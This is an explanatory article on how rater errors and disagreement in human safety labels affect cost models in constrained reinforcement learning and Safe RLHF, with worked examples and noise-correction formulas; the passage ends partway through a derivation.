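# Label noise, rater disagreement and unequal error costs in human safety labels

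## From a human safety label to a cost constraint

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a numerical reward scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The resulting rule, which maps situations to actions, is called the system's policy. Reward alone is a weak safeguard, because a car trained to arrive quickly is also rewarded for running a red light. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, called the cost, to measure harm and sets an upper limit on that number.

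Engineers often can't write the cost as a formula, so they train a model to predict it from human safety labels. A safety label is a rater's judgment that a situation, a stretch of behaviour or a piece of generated text is safe or unsafe, or that one of two is less safe than the other. Raters make mistakes, and even careful raters disagree, and both problems affect a policy trained under their labels.

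### A ceiling on expected cost

The usual mathematical frame is the constrained Markov decision process. It describes a task as a series of steps. At each step the system is in some state (for a car, its position and speed and the traffic around it), takes an action, collects a reward r and incurs a cost c. The action and chance together determine the next state. The task is then to find the policy that solves

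maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]  subject to  E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

Here E is the average over all random outcomes, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less, and d is the cost limit. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average total reward among those whose average total cost is at most d. Some papers, such as *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), drop γ and sum over a fixed number of steps, but the logic is the same.

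The ceiling d applies to the average cost. Suppose a chatbot's reply has a cost of 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The expected cost per reply is then the probability of an unsafe reply, so d = 0.01 permits one unsafe reply in a hundred on average, however bad that reply is.

The formula also assumes that c is known. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, give self-driving as an example where it isn't. The reward is easy to define as the time taken to reach the destination. The cost would have to cover every unsafe manoeuvre, such as aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes, and account for all nearby vehicles and pedestrians, which takes a lot of computation even in a realistic simulator. People also disagree about what counts as safe driving. Chirra and colleagues therefore keep the hand-written reward and learn the cost from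 an evaluator's feedback. A model trained on safety labels whose output is used as c is a cost model, or a cost classifier when that output is a probability of "unsafe".

### Verdicts and comparisons

Raters can give two kinds of label. A verdict classifies one item as safe or unsafe, while a comparison ranks two items without classifying either as safe or unsafe.

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2025) uses feedback from human raters on a driving simulator, in which a car had to get through an intersection or make a U-turn as fast as possible without a collision. Raters viewed recorded drives in pairs, labelled each drive safe or unsafe, and said which of the two did the task better. They compared drives only on task completion, because comparisons on safety are scarce and costly to collect. Raters gave one kind of feedback per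 run, in shuffled order, so that one judgment would not influence the other.

Gong and colleagues then trained a policy directly on these labels, using them to build a constraint without a separate cost model. Human judges who did not know which method had produced each drive rated 85% of this policy's drives safe, compared with 63% for a method that first learned reward and cost models and 77% for a policy trained on a single overall preference. The judges rated only a few dozen drives per method, so these differences are rough estimates. Even so, asking raters about safety separately seems to have been worthwhile.

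The formula needs a cost for each step, but the evaluator judges a whole stretch of driving. Chirra and colleagues ask the evaluator to mark a segment unsafe if the system enters an unsafe state at any point in it, and every state in the segment then gets that label. Harmless states just before or after a dangerous one are therefore labelled unsafe in the training data, even when the evaluator makes no mistakes. In their experiments the evaluator was a script with access to the real cost, so human error played no part. Shorter segments reduce the problem but take more effort to label.

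The best-documented scheme for language models comes from a group at Peking University. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers label pairs of questions and model answers in two stages. In the first stage, raters checked each pair against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime. A pair counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. Because raters judged the question and answer together, a harmful question with a good answer could still count as safe. In the second stage, raters ranked several answers to the same question separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The harmlessness ranking had to agree with the first stage, so a safe answer always ranked above a harmful one. Raters who thought a first-stage verdict was wrong could flag it for the research team to recheck.

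### The Safe RLHF cost model

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) turned labels of this kind into a constraint. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model on people's preferences. Safe RLHF trains a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a separate cost model on the harmlessness labels.

To learn a score from comparisons, one needs an assumption about how scores produce them. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry formula. If C(A) and C(B) are the costs of two replies, then

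P(rater judges A more harmful than B) = σ(C(A) − C(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

When two replies have equal scores, the probability is one half. A gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Because the probability depends only on the gap, adding 100 to every score changes nothing. Comparisons alone can therefore order replies from mild to vicious, but they can't establish where "unsafe" begins, and a constraint requires that threshold.

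Dai and colleagues get the missing line from the verdicts. Let A be the reply that the rater judged more harmful, and let s be +1 for a reply with an "unsafe" verdict and −1 for one with a "safe" verdict. For each pair the training loss, the quantity that training makes small, is

−log σ(C(A) − C(B)) − log σ(s(A)·C(A)) − log σ(s(B)·C(B))

The first part is the comparison term, which falls as C(A) rises above C(B). The other two parts form the classification term, which pushes the costs of unsafe replies above zero and those of safe replies below it. Dai and colleagues also interpret the classification term as a Bradley-Terry comparison, between each reply and an imaginary one whose cost is exactly zero, the boundary between safe and unsafe.

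An example shows how the two terms differ. Suppose A is unsafe with score 2 and B is safe with score −1. The comparison term is 0.05 and the classification term is 0.44, for a total of 0.49. If both scores rise by 2, to 4 and 1, the comparison term is still 0.05, but B's score now wrongly classifies it as unsafe, and the total rises to 1.38.

The trained cost model's scores are then used to set the constraint. Ideally, every reply would have to score zero or less. Dai and colleagues found that hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average score instead, to at most 0 in the first of three training rounds and at most −3 in the second and third. They enforced the limit with an adjustable penalty weight, the Lagrange multiplier. One reason to set the limit well below zero is that very safe replies have negative scores and can offset unsafe ones in the average, as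 when five replies at −1 cancel out one at +5.

Over the three rounds, the share of harmful replies on the project's test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. But the project's own crowdworkers judged the test replies as well as providing the training labels, so a kind of harm they tended to overlook would be missing from both. The design remains a common starting point. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) restates it as maximizing expected reward under a limit on expected cost and lists three later methods that build on it.

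Researchers disagree about whether the two terms should be combined. Dai and colleagues tried using a plain safety classifier as the source of cost and found it much less effective at reducing harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) instead trains the cost model on comparisons alone. It still treats scores above zero as harmful, although a pure comparison loss does not determine where zero should fall.

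Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* for dropping the comparisons, because the comparison term can outweigh the verdicts. A set of k replies yields k verdicts but k(k−1)/2 comparisons, so five replies give two comparisons for every verdict. In their example, two replies are both labelled safe, the first has a score of −0.9, and raters consistently find the second slightly more harmful. With two comparisons per verdict, the loss is smallest when the second reply scores about +0.1, which classes it as unsafe.

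The example depends on counting each verdict once. Dai and colleagues' published loss averages both terms over the same pairs, so a reply's verdict counts again in every pair that contains it, and the two terms grow together. With one verdict per comparison, the same calculation puts the second reply at −0.45, on the correct side. The objection holds for a cost model that weights the terms by raw counts, but not for the published formula.

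Pandit and colleagues ran the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 replies from a model trained with Safe RLHF. The cost model classified 94 as safe, while human experts judged at least 714 of the same replies safe. Dai and colleagues had reported about 86% accuracy for their final cost model on their own test data, so it did much worse when the prompts changed. Pandit and colleagues suspect that the cost model reacts to alarming keywords. For example, it scored as unsafe a reply that said picking a lock without a lockpick is unrealistic and suggested calling a locksmith. Their replacement, a classifier trained on 2,500 verdicts, did far better on these prompts. But they changed both the training data and the loss, so the result does not show that the comparison term caused the cost model's errors.

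### What it means for a label to be wrong

All such counts require a stated standard for which replies are safe, such as a written policy applied by careful experts. The reference verdict is the label that standard would give. "True label" and "truly unsafe" refer only to this verdict.

In the Safe RLHF project, the research team's own judgments were in practice the standard for labels. Candidates for the rating job had to reach 90% accuracy against the researchers' answer key, and about 70 of 200 did. The team then sampled at least a tenth of every batch and accepted the batch only if agreement was at least 90%. Dai and colleagues did not demand more because of the expense and because insisting on full agreement could import the research team's own biases.

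Different teams can define the correct label differently. Pandit and colleagues label a response unsafe if it contains anything that could assist malicious use, whatever the user's stated or presumed intent. By that rule, a realistic account of lock-picking written for a novelist is unsafe, but a rater who weighs the question and answer together might label it safe. The two raters are applying different standards, and neither has made a mistake. An error rate therefore only has meaning once one of the standards is fixed.

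With a standard in place, a rater can make two kinds of error. A missed hazard is an unsafe item that the rater labels safe (a false negative, if "unsafe" is the positive class), and the miss rate ρ₁ is the probability of this error on a truly unsafe item. A false alarm is a safe item that the rater labels unsafe (a false positive), and the false-alarm rate ρ₀ is the probability of this error on a truly safe item. The prevalence is the share of items that are truly unsafe.

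Missed hazards and false alarms seldom do equal damage. For robots whose safety depends on poorly understood physics, *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) requires an estimated safety function that misses no hazards, even if it raises false alarms. Human raters cannot meet this requirement, so the two error rates need to be tracked separately.

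The later calculations reuse the following invented example. A language model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are truly unsafe, a prevalence of 5%. One rater labels each output, with a miss rate of ρ₁ = 0.20 and a false alarm rate of ρ₀ = 0.02. The rater therefore misses 0.20 × 500 = 100 unsafe outputs and raises 0.02 × 9,500 = 190 false alarms.

| | Labelled unsafe | Labelled safe | Total |
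|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 400 | 100 (missed hazards) | 500 |
| Truly safe | 190 (false alarms) | 9,310 | 9,500 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The rater labels 400 + 9,310 = 9,710 outputs correctly, an accuracy of 97.1%, but labels one hazard in five as safe. A rater who labelled everything safe without reading it would score 95%. The total number of "unsafe" labels is also misleading. There are 590 for 500 real hazards, which looks like mild over-caution because the 190 false alarms outnumber the 100 missed hazards.

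The "unsafe" labels are also much less reliable than the "safe" labels. Of the 590 outputs labelled unsafe, 190 (32%) are harmless, while only about 1% of the 9,410 outputs labelled safe are hazards. The false-alarm rate is a tenth of the miss rate, but there are still nearly twice as many false alarms as misses because harmless outputs outnumber hazards nineteen to one.

These proportions depend on the batch as much as on the rater. Research datasets often contain far more hazards than ordinary use would, because their prompts aim to provoke harmful answers. In the larger version of BeaverTails, 55.36% of the labels were "unsafe". If the same rater labeled 10,000 outputs of which 55% were truly unsafe, accuracy would drop to 88.1%, while only 2% of the "unsafe" labels would be wrong. The rater would still miss one hazard in five, but this would leave 1,100 hazards labeled "safe" instead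 of 100.

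## How often safety labels are wrong, and why

The error rates in that example were invented. To measure the rates in a real dataset, experts have to carefully relabel a sample under the stated standard, which takes time. Most projects instead publish the share of cases in which two raters gave the same answer, which is easier to measure.

### Agreement between raters

In the larger version of BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues collected an average of 3.34 labels per question-answer pair, each from a different crowdworker. Dai and colleagues used the same two-stage scheme for Safe RLHF. They also tried a merged version in which raters gave one overall preference between two replies instead of judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

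| Dataset | What raters judged | Agreement | Lowest possible share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Safe or unsafe | 81.68% | 9.2% |
| BeaverTails | Which reply is less harmful | 60.91% | 19.5% |
| Safe RLHF | Safety | 66.53% | 16.7% |
| Safe RLHF | Helpfulness | 69.00% | 15.5% |
| Safe RLHF | Both merged into one preference | 61.65% | 19.2% |

The last column is calculated from the published rates, assuming those rates were computed over pairs of raters. When two raters give opposite answers about the same item, one of them must be wrong, whatever the reference verdict is. BeaverTails raters disagreed on 18.32% of verdicts, so at least half that share of the labels, about 9.2%, must be wrong.

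The Safe RLHF agreement rate for safety is lower than the 81.68% in BeaverTails, but it probably describes comparisons, since Dai and colleagues contrast it with the rate for the merged preference. Comparisons are harder to agree on. Agreement on the BeaverTails harmlessness rankings was only 11 points above the 50% expected by chance.

Merging the two questions made agreement worse. In the project's spot checks, the researchers' approval of the labels also fell, from at least 90% to below 80%. A likely reason is that a merged question leaves each rater to decide how much harm a useful answer can excuse. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, one model reply might refuse and another might answer thoroughly. The refusal is safer but the thorough answer is more helpful, so a rater's overall preference depends on how they weigh safety against helpfulness.

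Disagreement between raters puts a lower limit on their error rate, but high agreement doesn't show that errors are rare, because raters can make the same mistakes. If two raters each have the error rates from the earlier example, a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, and err independently, they agree on 94.7% of the 10,000 outputs but on only 68% of the 500 hazards, and they both pass 20 hazards as safe. If they instead had the same training and overlook the same things, so that their mistakes coincide exactly, their agreement rises to 100% although neither is more accurate, and they both pass 100 hazards as safe.

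Raters also agree sometimes by chance. Kappa, a common correction for this, is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Two people who each labeled 55.36% of items unsafe at random would agree on 50.6% of them, so the BeaverTails verdicts have a kappa of about 0.63. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.786 for three annotators who applied a written policy from the industry consortium MLCommons to replies obtained with nine attack methods. The written policy may have raised agreement, but replies to deliberate attacks may also be easier to classify.

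Agreement also varies with the material. Ji and colleagues gave 140 provocative prompts to four language models and had human raters, GPT-4 and their own classifier judge the answers. The three sets of judgments differed much more on answers from the two models with little safety training than on answers from the two safer ones. A labelling team's agreement rate can therefore rise because the model whose answers it labels has become safer.

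### Errors found by an algorithm

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, searched for label errors automatically. Their program turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. They assume that a text and its nearest neighbours share the same true label, so any disagreement among their recorded labels comes from labelling errors. The program counts how often three neighbouring labels are all safe, all unsafe or mixed, and uses these counts to calculate the miss rate, the false-alarm rate and the prevalence. It then flags the labels that differ most from those of their neighbours.

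| Dataset | Labels flagged | Estimated false-alarm rate | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 6.96% | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.46% | 12.5% | 10.7% |
| Anthropic harmlessness data | 15.11% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Anthropic red-team data | 12.36% | 17.4% | 18.7% |

Some of the flagged labels are plainly wrong. In BeaverTails, a user asked how to hack Amazon for free books, and the model answered that there is no legal way to do it. The label was "unsafe". In Safe RLHF, a list of insults for French people was labeled "safe".

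Zhu and colleagues state, however, that people did not verify all of the flagged errors. Their human check covered 2,000 online comments from another dataset, Civil Comments, half flagged and half not. In-house workers relabelled the comments on which the program and the original label disagreed. Classifiers trained on the cleaned labels matched the labels from this check better than classifiers trained on the original labels did. This supports the method for toxic comments, but not directly for chatbot conversations.

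The two Anthropic figures are weak evidence of how often raters err, because Zhu and colleagues converted the original labels. Anthropic's harmlessness data record which of two conversations is less harmful. Zhu and colleagues split each pair and labelled the less harmful conversation safe and the other harmful. When both are harmful, one of those labels is wrong even if the rater chose correctly. They acknowledge this, and when they kept the pairs together, the program flagged 5.4% instead of 15.11%. The red-team data come from testers who tried to provoke harmful answers. Zhu and colleagues cut those conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange the label of the whole conversation. One flagged exchange inherited the label "harmful", although the user asks for help with a plan and the assistant asks what kind of help.

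BeaverTails and Safe RLHF are more informative, and the program probably flagged too few of their labels. The estimated error rates for BeaverTails imply that about 13% of its labels are wrong, nearly twice the 6.96% that the program flagged. The flagged share is also below the 9.2% implied by rater disagreement alone. Zhu and colleagues describe their cleaning as conservative.

The 13% estimate may also be unreliable. The nearest-neighbour assumption is weak for this kind of data, because a refusal and a compliant answer to the same question share many words and so may be neighbours. The estimates for Civil Comments also look wrong. They imply that raters called 29.7% of harmless comments toxic, yet only about one in eleven of all comments has a harmful label. Unless Zhu and colleagues rebalanced the data before estimating, the two figures can't both be right.

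Better classifier scores after cleaning are weak evidence that the corrections are right. On BeaverTails, the accuracy of a BERT classifier (a small language model) rose from 88.44% to 92.14%, but the program had cleaned the test labels as well as the training labels. On test items where the original and cleaned labels agreed, accuracy rose only from 91.64% to 92.05%.

An audit can also compare labels with a written policy. Suleymanov and colleagues had language models argue for and against a reply, citing policy clauses, and then had another model score it. They report finding some label noise in existing benchmarks. But a label that conflicts with the policy isn't necessarily wrong. The best automated judge they tested matched 93% of the labels in a 180-item sample from Safe RLHF and 80% in a BeaverTails sample of the same size. BeaverTails may have less accurate labels, or it may define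 harm more broadly. For example, its instructions class strong subjective opinions on political questions as unsafe.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Some labels are unreliable because the rater would answer differently on another day. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in two datasets, PRISM, in which people scored chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The paper used embeddings to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

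By that measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The median rate across individual raters was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms, from which they conclude that inconsistency is routine and does not come from a few bad raters.

The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. The average gap over all 683 pairs was 23.7 points, which is only possible if the 136 inconsistent pairs differed by more than 58 points on average. But in 44 of those pairs, the rater scored exactly the same prompt and reply twice, and the two scores differed by an average of 35 points. The overall rate for PRISM is therefore uncertain.

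Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 exact repeats, the rater had no real opinion to report. One person scored the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In 14 cases, the rater seemed to have formed a view on the spot. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like careless reading, and one looked like a real opinion that had not yet settled. The categories come from survey research, where Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart.

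PluriHarms is more relevant here than scores for greetings, which are not safety labels. Its 673 pairs of ratings all come from seven pairs of prompts. In four of the seven, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a careful rater should have scored them differently. The 35.7% inconsistency rate therefore includes some good judgments.

The other three pairs of prompts are a cleaner test because each asked for the same thing in different words. Of 281 pairs of ratings, 70.8% were within 15 points of each other, 12.5% differed by 16 to 30 points, and 16.7% differed by more than 30. One rater gave 100 to a request for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it. Three pairs of prompts are a narrow basis for a general rate, but in a small additional survey with lightly reworded prompts, about 13% of raters gave inconsistent scores. Where one prompt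 in a pair was clearly worse, 7.9% of the ratings put the two in the wrong order by more than 15 points.

### What filtering removes

In PluriHarms, such errors skewed the average harm rating, whereas random errors would largely cancel out over many raters. Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median level of inconsistency, and the less consistent half gave harm ratings 13.19 points lower on average. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Dropping the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

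The paper's abstract describes the 13 points as the effect of filtering, but the main text describes them as the gap between the two halves. If the halves are equal in size, dropping one would move the overall average by about 6.6 points. That is still enough to change the verdict on many borderline prompts, especially when only a few raters have judged each one.

PluriHarms has no reference verdicts, so there is no way to check whether filtering out inconsistent raters improves its verdicts. These raters may skim, miss the danger in a prompt and score it too low, in which case filtering would remove errors. But some raters may be both more tolerant and less certain than others. Removing them would make the dataset stricter by excluding their opinions, and would treat differences in values as mistakes.

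The limits of the scale could also produce part of the correlation. A rater who gives nearly everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent, and will look both strict and reliable. If most of the prompts are fairly harmful, more raters will cluster near the top of the scale than near the bottom, and a consistency filter would favour raters who make few distinctions.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained little or none of their inconsistency, though they could not rule out small effects. A filter that removes inconsistent raters is therefore less likely to exclude one social group, but a project also can't use raters' backgrounds to screen out inconsistent ones in advance. The filter may still remove a point of view, because the excluded raters were more permissive whatever their background.

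Projects could check the changed verdicts by having experts apply the written standard to a sample of those prompts. They could also keep the inconsistent raters, ask them the same question several times and average their answers. Someone who answers 20, 60 and 40 is inconsistent, but the average of 40 still suggests a fairly permissive view. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting would improve a model trained on the labels.

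Consistency checks also miss some errors, because a rater who misunderstands the instructions in the same way every time will pass all the checks.

### Judging the question instead of the answer

Raters for the BeaverTails project had to judge each question and answer together. In the first two weeks, they gave the verdict and the rankings in a single step, and they often disagreed with the researchers about what counts as a harmless response to a harmful prompt. The research team rejected every batch from those two weeks.

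The instructions that Ji and colleagues published make the safety label depend heavily on the model's answer. If a user makes an antisemitic claim and the model agrees, the exchange is unsafe because the model did not object. A reply that drink-driving is illegal, "but please drive slowly when you do", is also unsafe. One false account of what happened on 6 January 2021 counts as safe because its error has no bearing on safety, law or morality. A rater who reacts to the topic, or who marks down every factual mistake, will mislabel some of these examples.

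Over two months, agreement between the raters and the researchers rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. The project used the researchers' judgments as its standard, so these figures are a better estimate of accuracy than the agreement rates between crowdworkers. By that standard, about a third of the early labels and about a tenth of the later ones were probably wrong.

Ji and colleagues credit much of the improvement to the switch to two stages, which replaced one broad question about harm with a series of yes-or-no questions. They estimate the gain from this change at about 15%. The new format may not explain all of that gain, because the raters were also gaining experience during those months and the two teams discussed difficult cases almost daily. The improvement does show that many of the early errors came from unclear instructions, so checking for careless or inconsistent raters would not have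 removed them.

Raters still sometimes labeled the answer according to the question. The flagged Amazon exchange, in which a harmless answer follows a question about hacking, looks like an example. In a cost model, this mistake mostly adds false alarms, because refusals and helpful warnings get the label that the question deserves.

### Rare hazards

Experiments on visual search suggest that people miss more targets when targets are rare, unlike the rater in the earlier example, whose miss rate was the same whether 5% or 55% of the outputs were unsafe. People who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport screeners look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10%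 did, and 30% when 1% did.

If safety raters behave the same way, a miss rate measured on a provocative research dataset will understate the miss rate on ordinary traffic. A rater who misses 7% of hazards when half the outputs are unsafe might miss 20% when only one in twenty is.

Rarity can also cause false positives. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people a long series of dots that ranged from blue to purple. As blue dots became rare, people began to call some purple dots blue. Similarly, when threatening faces became rare, people saw neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they judged innocuous ones to be unethical. Warning people about the effect and paying them to resist it did not eliminate it.

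Both results can hold for safety labels because they concern different tasks. A rater has to find a dangerous line of code in a long answer, and the search experiments suggest that raters will overlook such lines more often when they are rare. A mildly rude reply is easy to see, and the rater only has to decide whether it is rude enough to flag, so the second experiment suggests more false alarms when such replies are rare.

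The size of either effect in safety labelling is unknown, because neither experiment used safety labels for AI systems and none of the labelling projects above varied the share of hazards while keeping the items the same. Either effect could matter in Safe RLHF, where each round of training made harmful replies rarer. From the second round on, Dai and colleagues added prompts from researchers who attacked the model, partly to keep the mix of prompts balanced. Their cost model matched 95.62% of the safety verdicts in the first round, but only 84.54% and 85.88% in the next two. The later replies may have been harder to judge, or the raters' idea of "unsafe" may have shifted. Showing raters some first-round replies again in the third round would help separate the two explanations.

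Fatigue is another plausible cause, though there is little direct evidence for it. The crowdworkers on both Peking University projects worked eight-hour days, and Dai and colleagues arranged regular meetings to relieve the stress of the material. But the quality checks averaged agreement over whole batches, so they would not show a decline during a shift.

Every rate given so far comes from short material, such as a single prompt, an exchange or a conversation. AI agents that carry out tasks with software can leave records of hundreds of actions, of which perhaps one is unsafe. A rater has to find that action and remember enough of what came before to recognise it as unsafe. If one unsafe action makes the whole record unsafe, overlooking it produces a missed hazard. None of these studies tested raters on such records, but there is good reason to expect more misses than the 11% that Zhu and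 colleagues estimated for BeaverTails.

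## Models of error in safe-or-unsafe labels

An engineer who knows how often raters err can correct for their mistakes on average, even without knowing which labels are wrong. The correction depends on an assumption about which items raters tend to get wrong. The simplest assumption is that every label is equally likely to be wrong. A more realistic one is that unsafe and safe items have separate error rates, and the most general is that the error rate can vary from item to item. These models all describe verdicts on single outputs, so comparisons between two outputs require a different model.

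For an item x, η(x) is the probability that x is truly unsafe, and η̃(x) is the probability that a rater labels it unsafe. Although a written standard gives each item one verdict, η(x) can lie between 0 and 1 because x stands for what the classifier can detect about an item. Items that share the same detectable features can have different reference verdicts. If 30 out of 100 such items are truly unsafe, η(x) is 0.3.

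### One error rate for every item

Under symmetric noise, every label has the same probability ρ of being wrong, whatever the item, and ρ is below one half. This describes a rater who understands everything and sometimes presses the wrong button. An item then gets an "unsafe" label either because it is unsafe and the rater was right, or because it is safe and the rater slipped:

η̃(x) = (1 − ρ)η(x) + ρ(1 − η(x)) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)η(x)

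With ρ = 0.1, raters label a certainly unsafe item unsafe 90% of the time and a certainly safe item unsafe 10% of the time. An item with exactly a 0.5 probability of being unsafe is still labeled unsafe half the time. A classifier that learns η̃ accurately therefore makes the same safe-or-unsafe decisions as one trained on perfect labels. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) call this property immunity in *Label Noise*.

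Immunity holds when training minimises the number of wrong decisions. That number is hard to minimise directly, so engineers use smoother losses, such as the logarithmic loss in the classification term of Safe RLHF. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014) points out that the standard convex losses, including this one, do not guarantee immunity even when the noise is symmetric. The logarithmic loss grows without limit as a score moves further from the recorded label, so a few wrong labels on clear-cut items can shift the boundary of a simple classifier. A model flexible enough to learn η̃ exactly doesn't have this problem. The same paper proves that some losses that level off, such as the sigmoid loss, tolerate symmetric noise, but these are harder to minimise.

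Symmetric noise also makes a classifier less confident. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Binary classification with corrupted labels*, note that flipping a label with probability ρ is equivalent to replacing it with a coin toss with probability 2ρ. On average, training on the noisy labels is therefore like training on clean labels with an added penalty for doing badly on coin tosses. The penalty's weight is 2ρ/(1 − 2ρ), which is 0.25 when ρ = 0.1 and 4 when ρ = 0.4. Since nobody can predict a coin toss, the penalty favours scores near zero. A small penalty can help on a small dataset, because it stops the classifier from becoming overconfident.

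Safety labels seldom fit the symmetric model. A rater can easily overlook one dangerous line in a long answer, but is less likely to imagine one that isn't there. The rater in the running example misses 20% of hazards and wrongly flags only 2% of safe items.

### Separate rates for misses and false alarms

Class-conditional noise allows for this difference by using a miss rate ρ₁ for truly unsafe items and a false-alarm rate ρ₀ for truly safe ones. Lee and Barber compare it to a medical test whose false-negative and false-positive rates differ but are the same for every patient. Under this model, raters are as likely to miss a bomb recipe as a slightly excessive drug dose, and as likely to flag a bread recipe as a polite refusal to help with a burglary.

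The probability of an "unsafe" label again has two parts. If the item is truly unsafe, the rater gives that label with probability 1 − ρ₁. If it is truly safe, the rater does so with probability ρ₀. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

η̃(x) = (1 − ρ₁)η(x) + ρ₀(1 − η(x)) = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)η(x)

For the rater in the running example, the noisy probability is η̃(x) = 0.02 + 0.78η(x). As the true probability rises from 0 to 1, the noisy one rises only from 0.02 to 0.80, so the errors compress the scale to a width of 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ = 0.78.

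Compression keeps the items in the same order as long as ρ₀ + ρ₁ is below 1, so an item with a higher η also has a higher η̃. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016) prove in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* that every threshold on the true scale matches some threshold on the noisy scale, so both scales offer the same trade-offs between missed hazards and false alarms. A team that wants experts to review the 100 riskiest replies can use the noisy scores as they are.

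A fixed cut, however, corresponds to a different true probability on the noisy scale. Suppose a team blocks every reply with a noisy score above 0.5. That score corresponds to a true probability of (0.5 − 0.02)/0.78, or about 0.62, so replies with a true probability between 0.50 and 0.62 are not blocked, although they are more likely unsafe than safe. To block everything above a true probability of 0.5, the team would have to cut the noisy scores at ½(1 + ρ₀ − ρ₁), which is 0.41. A team that considers missed hazards worse than false alarms would choose another cut, but would have to convert it in the same way. The compression also makes a cost limit of one unsafe reply in a hundred unreachable if the cost is the noisy score, because even a perfectly safe policy would average 0.02.

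*Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise* (Reeve and Kabán, 2019) studies a classifier that labels an item by a vote among its most similar neighbours. When safe and unsafe items are mislabelled at different rates, the ordinary majority vote does not approach the best possible classifier, however many labels it has. A version that estimates the two error rates and adjusts the vote threshold to match approaches it, and under the paper's assumptions learns almost as fast as it would from perfect labels.

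### Recovering the true prevalence

The same formula corrects a count of hazards. Averaged over all items, it becomes

share labelled unsafe = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) × prevalence

so the prevalence is (share labelled unsafe − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁). In the running example, the rater labelled 590 of 10,000 outputs unsafe, a share of 5.9%. The corrected estimate is (0.059 − 0.02)/0.78 = 0.05, which matches the true prevalence of 5%. With more than two categories, such as several types of harm, the error rates form a table called the noise transition matrix, and the true shares come from solving a set of linear equations, as *DELTA* (2025), a paper on training generative models with imperfect labels, sets out.

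Errors in the assumed rates carry over into the estimate. If the analyst wrongly takes ρ₀ to be 0.03, the result is (0.059 − 0.03)/0.77, or 3.8%, so an error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate lowers the estimate by about a quarter. A ten-point error in the miss rate has a smaller effect, with a ρ₁ of 0.30 giving 5.7%. The false-alarm rate matters more because 9,500 of the outputs are safe, so each extra point attributes another 95 of the 590 "unsafe" labels to false alarms.

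The estimated prevalence also depends on the choice of error model. The rater in the example gets 2.9% of all labels wrong. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise at that rate would estimate a prevalence of only 3.2%.

### Natarajan's corrected loss

Correcting a count is simple, but a cost-sensitive classifier has to learn from individual labels. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) changes the training loss so that label errors cancel out on average.

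Take one item and one score from the classifier. Let U be the ordinary loss if the item's label is "unsafe", and S the ordinary loss if the label is "safe". The aim is to find two replacement losses, U′ and S′, whose average over the rater's possible labels equals the loss under the true label. There are two cases to satisfy:

truly unsafe item: (1 − ρ₁)U′ + ρ₁S′ = U

truly safe item: ρ₀U′ + (1 − ρ₀)S′ = S

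These are two equations with two unknowns, and the solution is

U′ = [(1 − ρ₀)U − ρ₁S] / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

S′ = [(1 − ρ₁)S − ρ₀U] / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

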